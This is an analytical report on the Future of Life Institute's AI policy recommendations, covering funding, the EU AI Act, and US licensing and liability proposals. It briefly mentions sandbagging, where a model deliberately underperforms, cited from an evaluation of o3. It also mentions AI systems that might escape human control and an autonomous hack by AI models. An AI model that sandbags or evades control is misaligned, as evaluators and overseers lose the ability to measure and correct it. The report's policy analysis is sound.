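# The Future of Life Institute's policy submissions and recommendations on AI governance

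## The institute, its policy papers and how influence can be judged

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, mainly artificial intelligence but also biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its founders launched it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2014, according to FLI's *Our history*. It is best known for the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Less visibly, since opening a Brussels office in 2021, FLI has sent many papers recommending specific AI rules to the European Union, the US Congress and federal agencies, the British government and the United Nations. The recommendations are public, but it is much harder to tell whether they changed a law. The answer depends partly on who wrote the papers, how they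 were funded, and how far along each law was when they arrived.

### Staff, money and lobbying

Co-founder Victoria Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who ran FLI in its first years, according to FLI's *About us*. She still sits on the five-member board. The other members are the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, founder and chair; Anthony Aguirre, president and chief executive; Meia Chita-Tegmark, secretary; and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who has donated to FLI. In July 2026, FLI's *Our people* listed 38 staff, 20 of them under policy. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, directs policy worldwide. Michael Kleinman heads the US work, Risto Uuk the European and Oliver Ritchie the British. FLI does most of its policy work in Washington, California and Brussels and at the UN in New York and Geneva, according to its *Policy and Research*.

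Elon Musk funded FLI's first research grants soon after it was founded. The institute now relies mainly on an unconditional gift made in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. FLI's *Finances* calls Buterin its largest donor by far and states that he has no role in its decisions. It also states that FLI takes no money from governments, Big Tech or any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. Staff develop the policy positions and the board checks that they fit the mission, so Tallinn, as a board member, is the only donor with a say in them.

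In 2022 FLI gave $372.7 million to charitable organisations and received less than $22,000 in donations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement*, and it ended that year with $11.6 million in net assets. In 2025 it took in $45.4 million and spent $46.2 million. Nearly all of that income, $45.2 million, came from the Lightcone Foundation, on whose board Aguirre sits, according to the notes to FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025. Yet FLI says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that its operating budget comes from the endowment that Buterin's gift created. Both could be true if Lightcone now held the endowment, but neither the accounts nor FLI's explanations confirm that it does.

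FLI gave more than half of its 2025 spending, $26.7 million, to other charities as grants. It spent the remaining amount, about $19.5 million, on its own programmes and running costs, roughly three times as much as in 2023. It spent $5.0 million on payroll and $5.8 million on marketing and communications.

Declared lobbying spending is small beside these sums. In the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby EU institutions, FLI put its 2024 costs at €446,619, under 3 percent of the $17.4 million in total expenses that ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* gives for that year. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* checked the register entry in March 2026 and confirmed that the figure covers salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. Six people did the work, equal to 3.25 full-time posts. In the United States, FLI lobbies through the law firm Dentons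 US LLP, and Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* puts the total across its filings at about $450,000 through March 2026. This total is cumulative, so it is not directly comparable with the one-year European figure. The earlier US filings, collected in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute*, mostly list bills on federal spending and research, such as the US Innovation and Competition Act of 2021.

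None of these figures is a good guide to influence. For example, in its entry in the Lobbyregister, Germany's federal lobby register (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), FLI declares zero euros and zero staff time for lobbying in 2025. But in the same entry it lists three people who lobby for it (Brakel, Tegmark and Anna Hehir, its head of military AI governance) and describes occasional events and direct meetings with members of the Bundestag.

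### The papers and when they arrive

Officials usually begin the process of making a law by consulting the public and publishing a draft. Legislators then amend the draft and negotiate the final text, and agencies later write the detailed rules. An early request can change more because less has been decided, but its effect is harder to trace because many people revise the text afterwards.

Consultation responses, which are written comments to a government body that has asked for views, can come early or late in policymaking. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) commented on a draft EU regulation about enforcement proceedings by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. It had commented on another draft, about evaluations and enforcement, in April. Because the Act itself is fixed by that stage, a comment can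 affect how the AI Office opens a case or what a company must hand over, but not which companies have duties. In the United States, FLI responded to four federal bodies within three days in February 2024, according to the dates in its *Archives*. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was preparing its work under President Biden's order on AI. A US agency that proposes a binding rule must respond to significant comments, but one that only requests information does not have to.

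A position paper argues for changes to an existing bill, and is most useful when it includes replacement wording that a legislator can propose unaltered. FLI's recommendations of 16 May 2024 on the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, a 2023 Senate bill, came at this stage, as did its amendments on general-purpose AI in Brussels. An outside group has its best chance of traceable influence here, because legislators' staff are short of time and a paragraph already in legal language saves them some. The bill can still fail, or the paragraph can be dropped in the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle an EU law.

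Tegmark testified on general-purpose AI in the European Parliament in March 2022, while members were still working on their version of the AI Act. A hearing puts an argument on the public record and before legislators who may never read a position paper, but a witness seldom gets to discuss the wording of a clause.

FLI published interim recommendations for the AI Action Summit on 26 November 2024, eleven weeks before governments met in Paris. Such summits usually produce a non-binding declaration. Recommendations can lead to a sentence in that declaration, or to a promise that a government later turns into a rule.

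When FLI drafts a law, it writes the whole bill, as it did with the AI Child Safety Act of July 2026. The draft comes before the formal legislative process and has no effect unless a legislator adopts it. If one does, it is easy to compare FLI's draft with the bill the legislator introduces. Most bills in most legislatures fail, so even a draft with a sponsor may not become law.

Some of FLI's policy publications make no request of any public body. Kleinman's (2026) response to the US midterm elections in *Statement*, headlined "The pro-human movement is winning", is campaigning and belongs in a separate category from policy submissions and recommendations.

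FLI also runs tools for people who may never read its policy papers. Its AI Act website carries the full text of the law and a Compliance Checker, a series of questions that shows a company in about ten minutes how the Act affects it. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* covers the law every two weeks and has more than 50,000 subscribers, according to *Risto Uuk*, his profile at the Brussels research centre CERRE. Officials and compliance officers who look up an article of the Act on FLI's site are using the website of an organisation that lobbies on the Act, and FLI uses the site's *About us* page to invite questions about its own recommendations. FLI also says there that it works closely with leading AI developers to prepare its policy positions, although it refuses their money. The tools make FLI familiar and give it a reputation for competence, but they are weak evidence that it changed any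 clause of the Act.

### Three recurring ideas

The papers differ a good deal in audience and tone, but most of them return to a few proposals.

One recommendation is to put legal duties on the makers of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, including ones its maker did not plan for, and which other companies build products on. For example, a software firm might use another company's language model to build a tool for sorting job applications, which a hospital then buys to hire nurses. The AI Act calls the model company and the software firm providers, because each develops something and puts it on the market, and calls the hospital the deployer, because it uses the tool in its own work. If the model gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names, the hospital cannot retrain it, and the software firm may not be able to either. A law that regulates only the finished hiring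 tool would place the duty on companies that may be unable to fix the fault. The counter-argument is that a model's maker cannot foresee every use and should not answer for all of them.

Another is approval before release. Under licensing, a developer may not release a system, or in stricter versions may not build it, until a public authority has approved it. The developer therefore has to show that the system is safe, instead of the government having to show that it is dangerous. A milder form is third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body, and not just the maker, must check that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. Requiring approval delays releases, and it depends on an authority that can tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

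Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, applies after the harm has occurred. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show that the company was at fault. This matters with AI because outsiders can rarely reconstruct why a system acted as it did. Companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to be careful beforehand, and no official has to judge the system in advance. But liability deters companies less when the possible damage exceeds everything they own, and FLI worries most about very large damage.

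### Telling influence from access and agreement

FLI influenced a law if the law would have been different without FLI's involvement. Nobody can observe what the law would have been in that case, so the evidence is always indirect, and people often substitute something easier to observe.

The most common substitute for direct evidence of influence is access, meaning that officials hear an organisation out. Tegmark briefed members of the House of Representatives' AI task force on deepfakes in April 2024, and FLI describes him as the first civil society leader to do so. This shows only that members listened. Nor is influence proven when a law contains a rule FLI asked for, though such agreement is more tempting to cite because it looks like a result. The drafters may have settled on the rule before FLI asked for it, or many other groups may have asked for it too.

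A convincing case for influence needs several kinds of evidence, including proof that the request came before the decision, which is often hard to show. In the Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), FLI gave the regulation of general-purpose AI models as its aim for the AI Act, but it filed that entry on 26 June 2024, after EU legislators had given the Act their final approval. The entry therefore cannot show that the request came first, and the case has to rest on earlier papers. A year later, FLI declared in the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025) that it wanted the EU's code of practice for these models to require checks by qualified, independent third parties. That version of the entry dates from ten days before the Commission published the code, so it counts as a prior request, though a request first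 made that late would hardly have influenced the drafters.

The law should also match what FLI asked for, especially in the details, because broad agreement that AI should be safe is not evidence of influence. An unusual definition or threshold that appears first in FLI's paper and then in the law is strong evidence, since two drafters are unlikely to come up with it separately.

Credit from participants and observers is another kind of evidence, and its weight depends on the source. According to Uuk's CERRE profile, he contributed to the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Professional biographies flatter their subjects, so this adds little. An account in Politico, which NEWS.am summarised, is somewhat better evidence. According to that account, FLI influenced some of the Act's most controversial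 elements, and most observers agreed that the group had been effective in Brussels. But these are outsiders' impressions, and they don't link FLI to a particular clause. A legislator who named the paper behind an amendment would provide stronger evidence, as would an opponent who complained about the paper at the time.

Finally, other explanations for the rule have to be weaker. Checking this means looking for others who made the same request, an older law with the same rule, and signs that the drafters would have included it anyway.

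An invented case shows how these fit together. A parliament is debating a bill that would require AI developers to report serious accidents "promptly". In March a campaign group proposes a deadline of 72 hours and adds that the duty should cover accidents "during internal testing, whether or not the system is later released". In October the parliament passes the law with both changes, and the group claims credit for both. But the country's data protection law already gives companies 72 hours to report a leak of personal data, and two trade unions had asked for the same deadline in January, so the parliament would probably have adopted it without the group. The testing clause got less attention, but the group very likely caused it. Nobody else had proposed it, the law uses the group's exact words, and the committee chair told a newspaper where it came from.

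Public bodies rarely name the source of the ideas they adopt, but when they do, the origin is clear. In August 2018 California's legislature unanimously endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines that FLI had drawn up at a conference the year before. The endorsement was a resolution, however, and imposed no duty on any company.

The test can also miss real influence. A group may persuade legislators to drop a harmful clause, which leaves no trace in the final law. Or it may ask for a licence requirement and lose, but make a reporting duty look moderate by comparison. Only people who took part in the discussions could confirm such cases.

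## Duties on the makers of general-purpose AI: the EU submissions

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk and had to meet a list of safety requirements, while software for recommending films was not. A language model that could do both had no single intended purpose, and the draft left such models out, as the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes. In its early papers in Brussels, FLI tried to get the makers of these models covered by the law.

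### From one flaw to a legal duty

The first of these papers, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, came out on 4 August 2021, within four months of the draft Act. According to a student's summary, *Literature note on Future of Life, “FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act”*, FLI wanted risk assessments to cover all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuses. FLI's example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that often linked Muslims with shootings and bombs.

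FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, turned this concern into draft law. It argued that because many products rely on one general-purpose system, a fault in that system is "a single failure mode" for all of them. The bias in GPT-3, for example, could reach news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and small companies would discover it only when they experimented with the system. FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published two months later, added that a single language system could underlie several hundred products.

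FLI wanted the law to treat the maker of a general-purpose AI system as a provider, alongside any company that adapts the system for a regulated use. It argued that a company building on someone else's model did not choose its training data or design and so cannot understand all the risks, while the maker has the knowledge and money to find and fix faults. It cited ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, which had warned that compliance might be technically impossible for small downstream companies. FLI also argued that one assessment at the source would cost less than hundreds of separate ones.

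The argument is weakest on foresight. FLI wrote that developers are best placed to estimate how people will misuse their systems, but it also stressed that these systems surprise their developers. GPT-3, for example, unexpectedly learned to write simple programs. FLI conceded that nobody can foresee every use. Developers may still know more than anyone else, but that is a stronger reason to require them to investigate than to rely on what they find.

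FLI's proposed articles would have made providers of general-purpose AI fully meet the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, and meet the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. Providers would also have had to assess foreseeable misuse, inform their customers and register their systems. Before sale, a notified body (an outside organisation that a government has designated to check products) would have examined the provider's quality management and technical documentation.

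By July 2023 the trilogue had begun, and Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, kept these demands and added others, mainly a "know your customer" duty modelled on banking. A provider would ask what each customer planned to do with the system, check regularly that the customer was doing it, and restrict or withdraw access if a risk appeared. Microsoft had already proposed a version for sensitive areas. Brakel and Uuk also wanted the law to cover open-source systems, which anyone can download. They did not explain how a provider could check customers it has never dealt with, or withdraw a model that those customers have already copied.

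### Objections and replies

Microsoft told the Czech presidency of the Council that it saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI, according to PYMNTS. It held that the law should regulate risky uses and leave the underlying technology alone. FLI replied that software moves into new fields faster than the EU can pass laws, so the AI Act should cover general-purpose systems by default. FLI's argument is convincing where the fault lies in the model and the user cannot repair it, but less so for a model that customers use only to write advertising copy, which would have faced most of the same requirements.

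The Council proposed a compromise that let providers escape their duties by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. Brakel and Uuk wanted this clause deleted, because a large company could exclude those uses in one sentence and leave its smaller customers with all the work.

The other main objection was that the rules would hold back European companies. The French start-up Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha pressed this argument on their governments, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023). Cédric O, a former French minister who ran Mistral's EU relations, helped start a letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness.

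FLI answered that computing power, data and talent, not regulation, decide where AI companies succeed. Brakel and Uuk pointed to aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5 percent a year. Those figures show that a heavily regulated industry can grow, but not that regulation caused the growth or would be as cheap for a young company. Mistral's rise also weakened FLI's claim that the duty would fall almost entirely on rich American and Chinese multinationals.

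### Ten requests and the amended Act

The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The article numbers below follow the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| FLI's request | Result | The Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Define general-purpose AI by its ability to do many distinct tasks | Adopted | Article 3(63) defines the model this way; Article 3(66) defines systems built on one |
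| Put high-risk requirements on providers of general-purpose AI | Partly adopted | Article 53 requires documentation and information for customers; Article 55 adds risk duties for the most capable models |
| Third-party conformity assessment before sale | Refused | Article 55(1)(a) leaves testing to the provider; Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate models |
| Know-your-customer checks | Refused | No such duty; Article 53(1)(b) makes providers inform customers, not check them |
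| Cover open-source models | Partly adopted | Article 53(2) lifts the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk |
| No separate classes of general-purpose AI | Refused | Article 51 creates a class of models with systemic risk |
| Widen the ban on manipulation, including harm to society | Partly adopted | Article 5(1)(a) goes beyond subliminal methods and covers harm to groups, but does not name society |
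| Let the Commission add high-risk uses if one of two conditions holds | Refused | Article 7(1) still requires both |
| Protect whistleblowers | Adopted | Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive |
| Create an independent AI Office | Partly adopted | Article 64 places the Office inside the Commission |

The most important FLI proposal that the Act rejected is an outside check before sale, because FLI wanted it in every version of its proposal. The rejection of FLI's position on classes of models matters less. FLI had feared that lighter rules for models without downstream customers would tempt makers to shut out small European companies. The Act instead distinguishes models by capability and presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so makers gain nothing under that rule by turning customers away.

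The AI Act still contains a version of the clause that Brakel and Uuk wanted deleted. Under Article 25(2), if someone else turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one, the company must help the new provider comply, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. This exception is narrower than the Council's because it does not exempt a model's maker from Articles 53 and 55. In 2026 legislators strengthened the duty to help, which now includes disclosing known failure modes and giving technical access for testing, but they kept the exception.

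### Who moved the legislators

The most direct testimony to FLI's influence comes from Kai Zenner, adviser to Axel Voss, a centre-right German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act. In the November 2022 POLITICO article that NEWS.am summarised, Zenner called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and said they had legal and technical expertise but sometimes worried too much about technology. His opinion carries more weight than an outsider's because he was close to the drafting, but he named no clause that FLI had changed.

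It is also unclear whether FLI gave lawmakers some of its ideas in 2021 or found allies who already held them. In March 2022, FLI acknowledged that Voss had already suggested a version of its general-purpose proposal in a draft opinion for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. It also credited that committee with a version of its proposed right to complain, and the industry committee with versions of its ideas on test environments.

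There is a better case that FLI influenced the ban on manipulation. The Commission's draft covered only "subliminal" techniques, and FLI asked in March 2022 to remove that limit. By November, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members steering the Act through Parliament, was pressing for a more comprehensive ban, and the final Act has one. The timing is consistent with FLI's influence, but nothing in NEWS.am's summary connects Tudorache's position to FLI's paper.

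The Slovenian presidency added an article on general-purpose AI to the Council's text in the second half of 2021. FLI's August paper came early enough to have influenced it, but the article did nearly the opposite of what FLI wanted. Selling a general-purpose system would not by itself have brought that system under the Act, and whoever put it to a regulated use would have become the provider. FLI tried to reverse this with its 2022 amendments.

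By then other groups were making the same case. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reports that ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, signed a letter in October 2022 asking for duties on makers that apply before sale. FLI published the letter, so it deserves some credit for the coalition, but the signatories' support makes FLI's own contribution harder to isolate.

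ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, only days before the Council agreed to apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, which was too late to explain the Council's position. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes how that position left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. In February 2023 Parliament and Council were still postponing the subject, which Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) attributes to industry lobbying. By July Parliament had a full article of duties for makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. FLI's argument had been public for over a year by then, so it cannot explain the sudden change, but legislators and their voters had since begun using ChatGPT.

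Industry lobbying probably explains why several of FLI's recommendations were refused. The lobbying was still strong in November 2023, when FLI campaigned publicly against it in its newsletter, *Save the EU AI Act*. The duties on makers of general-purpose AI survived the final negotiations, but no participant has publicly credited FLI with saving them.

FLI probably helped bring the responsibility of makers under discussion before ChatGPT, and it had draft articles ready when legislators wanted them. The evidence that it influenced any particular clause is weaker. The whistleblower article matches FLI's request, but it refers to an existing EU directive that any drafter would have known. The Act's definition resembles the one FLI proposed in July 2023, but FLI had assembled that definition from the Council's and Parliament's texts.

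### Catastrophe and present harm

Some of FLI's critics in Brussels distrust its motives more than its amendments. They associate it with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often give priority to preventing human extinction. According to NEWS.am's summary, some feared that FLI's concern with unlikely threats would distract from more pressing problems.

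The criticism returned as enforcement approached. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a comment for the news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) described a contest between effective altruism and an older tradition of AI ethics based on human rights. He reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that their focus on catastrophe is gaining influence. An office with limited staff has to choose which risks to investigate first, and investigating whether a model could help build a weapon leaves less time to investigate whether it discriminates against job applicants.

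Brakel replied in the POLITICO interview that the two sets of problems are the same kind of failure at different scales. He cited plane crashes in which pilots could not override an autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on an algorithm built to maximise engagement. He argued that more powerful systems might cause worse harms.

FLI's papers partly support him. The 2022 proposals cite anti-Muslim bias, political microtargeting and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and chemical and biological weapons become prominent only in July 2023. But the papers don't show how officials will spend their time. The Act's heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk, and a smaller model can discriminate just as badly. FLI wanted full duties for all general-purpose models, which would have addressed this concern of the critics better than the Act does.

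### Liability, experts and enforcement

FLI also followed the AI Liability Directive, a separate Commission proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. FLI's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* lists an executive summary on the directive from November 2023. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so nothing FLI recommended on it became law, and FLI's approach in the EU now depends almost entirely on supervision.

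Part of that supervision falls to a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The draft rules required a qualified majority of the panel to send an alert. FLI's *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024) asked for a simple majority, since an alert does not oblige the Commission to act. It also asked for the experts' declarations of interest to be put online within two weeks, and for a public summary of what the AI Office decided after each alert. These requests fit FLI's earlier demand for a strong regulator, but not its oldest one, from 2021, when it wanted the EU's AI Board to change the Act "on its own and without restrictions", according to the *Literature note*. By March 2022 FLI wanted the Board only to monitor developments and advise.

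In 2025, FLI again asked for independent checks, this time as a requirement in the code of practice. The published code calls for independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, but it allows exceptions and companies need not sign. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, technology companies had structural advantages throughout the drafting and obtained a weaker code. When the European Union amended the Act in 2026, it removed the Commission's power to make a code binding across the EU.

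The 2026 amendments grew out of a campaign to simplify EU digital law. In July 2025, 43 associations had asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, as Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reported. The EU nevertheless reopened the Act and postponed the high-risk duties by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type of system, but rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

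Other parts of the amendments come closer to FLI's position. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office alone has supervised most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The law now also provides for the office to have adequate resources. A new ban covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, even if the maker never intended this, provided that the result was foreseeable and the safeguards were inadequate. In February 2024 FLI had instead proposed corporate criminal liability under the directive on violence against women, but the ban does make the maker responsible for foreseeable misuse, as FLI had wanted since 2021.

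Before those amendments passed, the Commission published draft rules for evaluating general-purpose models and punishing violations, and took comments from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). FLI's response, Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), is its most technical EU paper. It supported access to model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the power to make companies switch off logging that could reveal what the Commission was testing. Uuk cited the evaluation group METR, which had warned that its test of OpenAI's o3 could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

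Uuk also asked for access to versions of a model without its safety measures, since testing only the finished product can miss capabilities. He wanted confidentiality for companies that complain about a supplier they depend on, and a published summary of each evaluation. He asked the Commission to add periodic penalties, which grow until a company complies, for general-purpose models. The July amendments set such penalties for the AI systems that the Office supervises, but not for these models.

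FLI made a concession on the independence of evaluators. Uuk wanted experts to have no current ties to any model provider and to stay out of the industry for a year afterwards. But until August 2028 they could come straight from an AI company, because too few qualified people work elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency, which he used as a comparison, bars experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. FLI had argued in 2023 that companies could not be trusted to police themselves, yet its proposal would let an engineer evaluate a former employer's models within days of leaving. Staffing the evaluations with academics alone might be worse, though, if they lacked the skill to find problems.

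In November 2026 FLI commented on the matching rules for AI systems. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk and Eliška Andrš backed the draft's rules on limitation periods and access to case files. They also asked for equal treatment on time limits and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Uuk had asked for better protection for complainants in April.

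The proposed EU KIDS Act would bring AI companions and general chatbots under one set of child protection rules. FLI's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (December 2026) welcomes this and makes five recommendations, centred on Article 14, to address dangers such as emotional dependency and harmful replies to a child in crisis. FLI wants the protections "independently verified", having demanded outside checks for a broader group of products in 2022. Its American model bill, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), likewise requires independent testing before release.

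## Approval before release and liability for harm: the US submissions

In the EU, FLI had a draft law to amend, though legislators refused its request for an outside check before sale. Congress had no comparable bill, so FLI proposed its own system of licensing before release and liability for harm afterwards.

### Five versions of a licence

The proposal grew out of the open letter of March 2023, in which FLI asked for a pause of at least six months. Three weeks later, FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) listed what governments could do in the meantime. One measure was to require accredited auditors to certify powerful systems before companies deploy them, an idea FLI took from the EU's conformity assessments. Companies would also have to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of computing power to train a system.

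In October 2023 Tegmark took the idea of certification to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings where senators heard from experts. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) changed the certificate to a licence and compared it to the approval of aircraft and drugs. Tegmark argued that a disaster would hurt the industry more than oversight would. He wrote that the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. But he also blamed the costly rules that followed the accident, so his example shows that regulation can stop an industry too.

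The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave its most detailed version of the proposal in *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), its response to a Senate roadmap on AI policy. FLI dropped the release licence from its March 2025 submission for President Trump's AI Action Plan, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025). It asked instead for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control and for automatic off-switches in all advanced systems.

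The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, again included testing before release. It appears to be FLI's own draft of a federal law, not a bill before Congress, since FLI names Hamza Chaudhry as its author and gives no sponsor or bill number.

| Version | What triggers review | Who tests | What the developer must prove | What FLI would ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
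| April 2023 | General-purpose models, heavy use of computing power, or uses that affect people's rights or wellbeing | Accredited outside auditors | That it has taken appropriate measures against the risks | Nothing permanently |
| October 2023 | Highly capable general-purpose systems, and narrow systems for high-risk uses | Independent auditors, before training and before release | That the system is suitable for release | "Uncontrollable AI", until adequate safeguards exist |
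| June 2024 | Any one of several thresholds, such as 10²⁵ computing operations or 100 billion parameters | Government auditors, or independent ones with government accreditation | That the system is safe, secure and of net public benefit | Release of any system that fails this test |
| March 2025 | No review before release; large clusters of advanced chips need a renewable licence | No auditor | Nothing before release | Systems that might escape control (a moratorium), and superhuman persuasion |
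| December 2026 | FLI's summary gives no threshold | Independent testers, before use or release | FLI's summary does not specify | The most dangerous systems |

In its 2023 and 2024 submissions, FLI kept the burden of proof on the developer, but what the developer had to prove became harder. A company can test whether its model gives instructions for making a weapon, but it can hardly test whether a general-purpose system will do society more good than harm, because millions of people will use it in ways nobody planned.

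### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a large company finishes training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations, and the model is very good at finding flaws in software.

Under the 2024 proposal, the company is thirty times over the computing threshold, so it needs a licence. Independent auditors test the model, and the company has to show that releasing it is safe and benefits the public on balance. If the auditors find a serious unresolved risk, such as the model helping criminals break into hospital networks, they can forbid the release. If they approve it, monitoring continues, and the company is liable for harm even if it was careful.

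The December 2026 proposal apparently requires independent testing before a company uses a model at all. This would close a gap in the 2024 version, which concentrated on release, although a company can also do damage with a model it never releases. The new proposal would bar the release of models classed as the most dangerous, but FLI's summary does not define that class.

Under current law the company can release the model the same day. No federal law requires a risk evaluation first. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, includes only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. California's SB 53 requires the company to publish its safety framework and a report on the new model, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January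 2027.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wrote to federal agencies, which can do some things without a new law. Besides the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it wrote to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in February 2024 about AI governance and risk management. It also wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about extra export controls, and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about designing AI software to be secure from the start. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, so anything FLI gained from NIST's work under that order lost its legal basis within a year.

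### Objections to licensing

Some critics think the danger is too small to justify a licence. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng, a computer scientist, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" and compared AI to electricity, which has too many uses to list. If he is right, a licensing authority would delay useful products to prevent disasters that would not have happened anyway. Later events have weakened his view in at least one field, cybersecurity. In 2026 OpenAI models carried out a hack autonomously, and an article published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes how the incident pushed lawmakers towards mandatory testing.

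Others agree that there is some risk but want a different remedy. Ball's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* is a rival draft law that relies on company disclosure and the common law, the rules judges develop case by case. It includes a three-year "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules.

A more practical objection is that nobody yet knows how to do the tests well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a regulatory blueprint from OpenAI for relying on evaluation and audit methods that do not exist. FLI's plan relies on such methods even more heavily, since a failed test would block a release. FLI conceded in 2024 that no established benchmark could measure a model's capacity for hazardous behaviour without extensive testing. It argues that uncertainty should count against release, but an authority without good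 tests may still approve dangerous models or refuse harmless ones.

FLI also responded to the concern that licences favour large companies, arguing that small developers cannot afford to train the most powerful systems anyway. In June 2024, its computing threshold covered fewer than ten systems. Many more systems have passed it since, so the same threshold would now burden more companies than FLI intended.

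### Liability without fault

In April 2023 FLI asked for strict liability for every developer of general-purpose AI. By June 2024 it wanted strict liability only above 10²⁵ operations. Between roughly 10²³ and 10²⁵, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved it had taken reasonable care.

American courts already impose strict liability on "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are those that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that are not in common use. FLI argued in 2024 that advanced AI meets both conditions. It supported the claim about risk with a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about half of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. It supported the claim about common use by noting that only a handful of companies can train such models.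 Both claims are open to dispute. The researchers were judging advanced AI in general, not a model that a particular defendant had released. A court might well call the activity common because a great many people use these models, even though few companies train them.

In July 2026 FLI proposed a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), which declares the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. It applies if a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could recover full damages from any developer in the chain that produced the model, and the developers would then divide the cost. A company that publishes its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five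 years. Most companies that only build on the model or use it would be exempt, and they could no longer sign away this protection in a contract.

The bill is narrower than FLI's earlier proposals. It leaves out smaller harms and sets the computing threshold at 10²⁶, the figure in Biden's order. In 2024, FLI had rejected that figure in favour of the EU's lower one.

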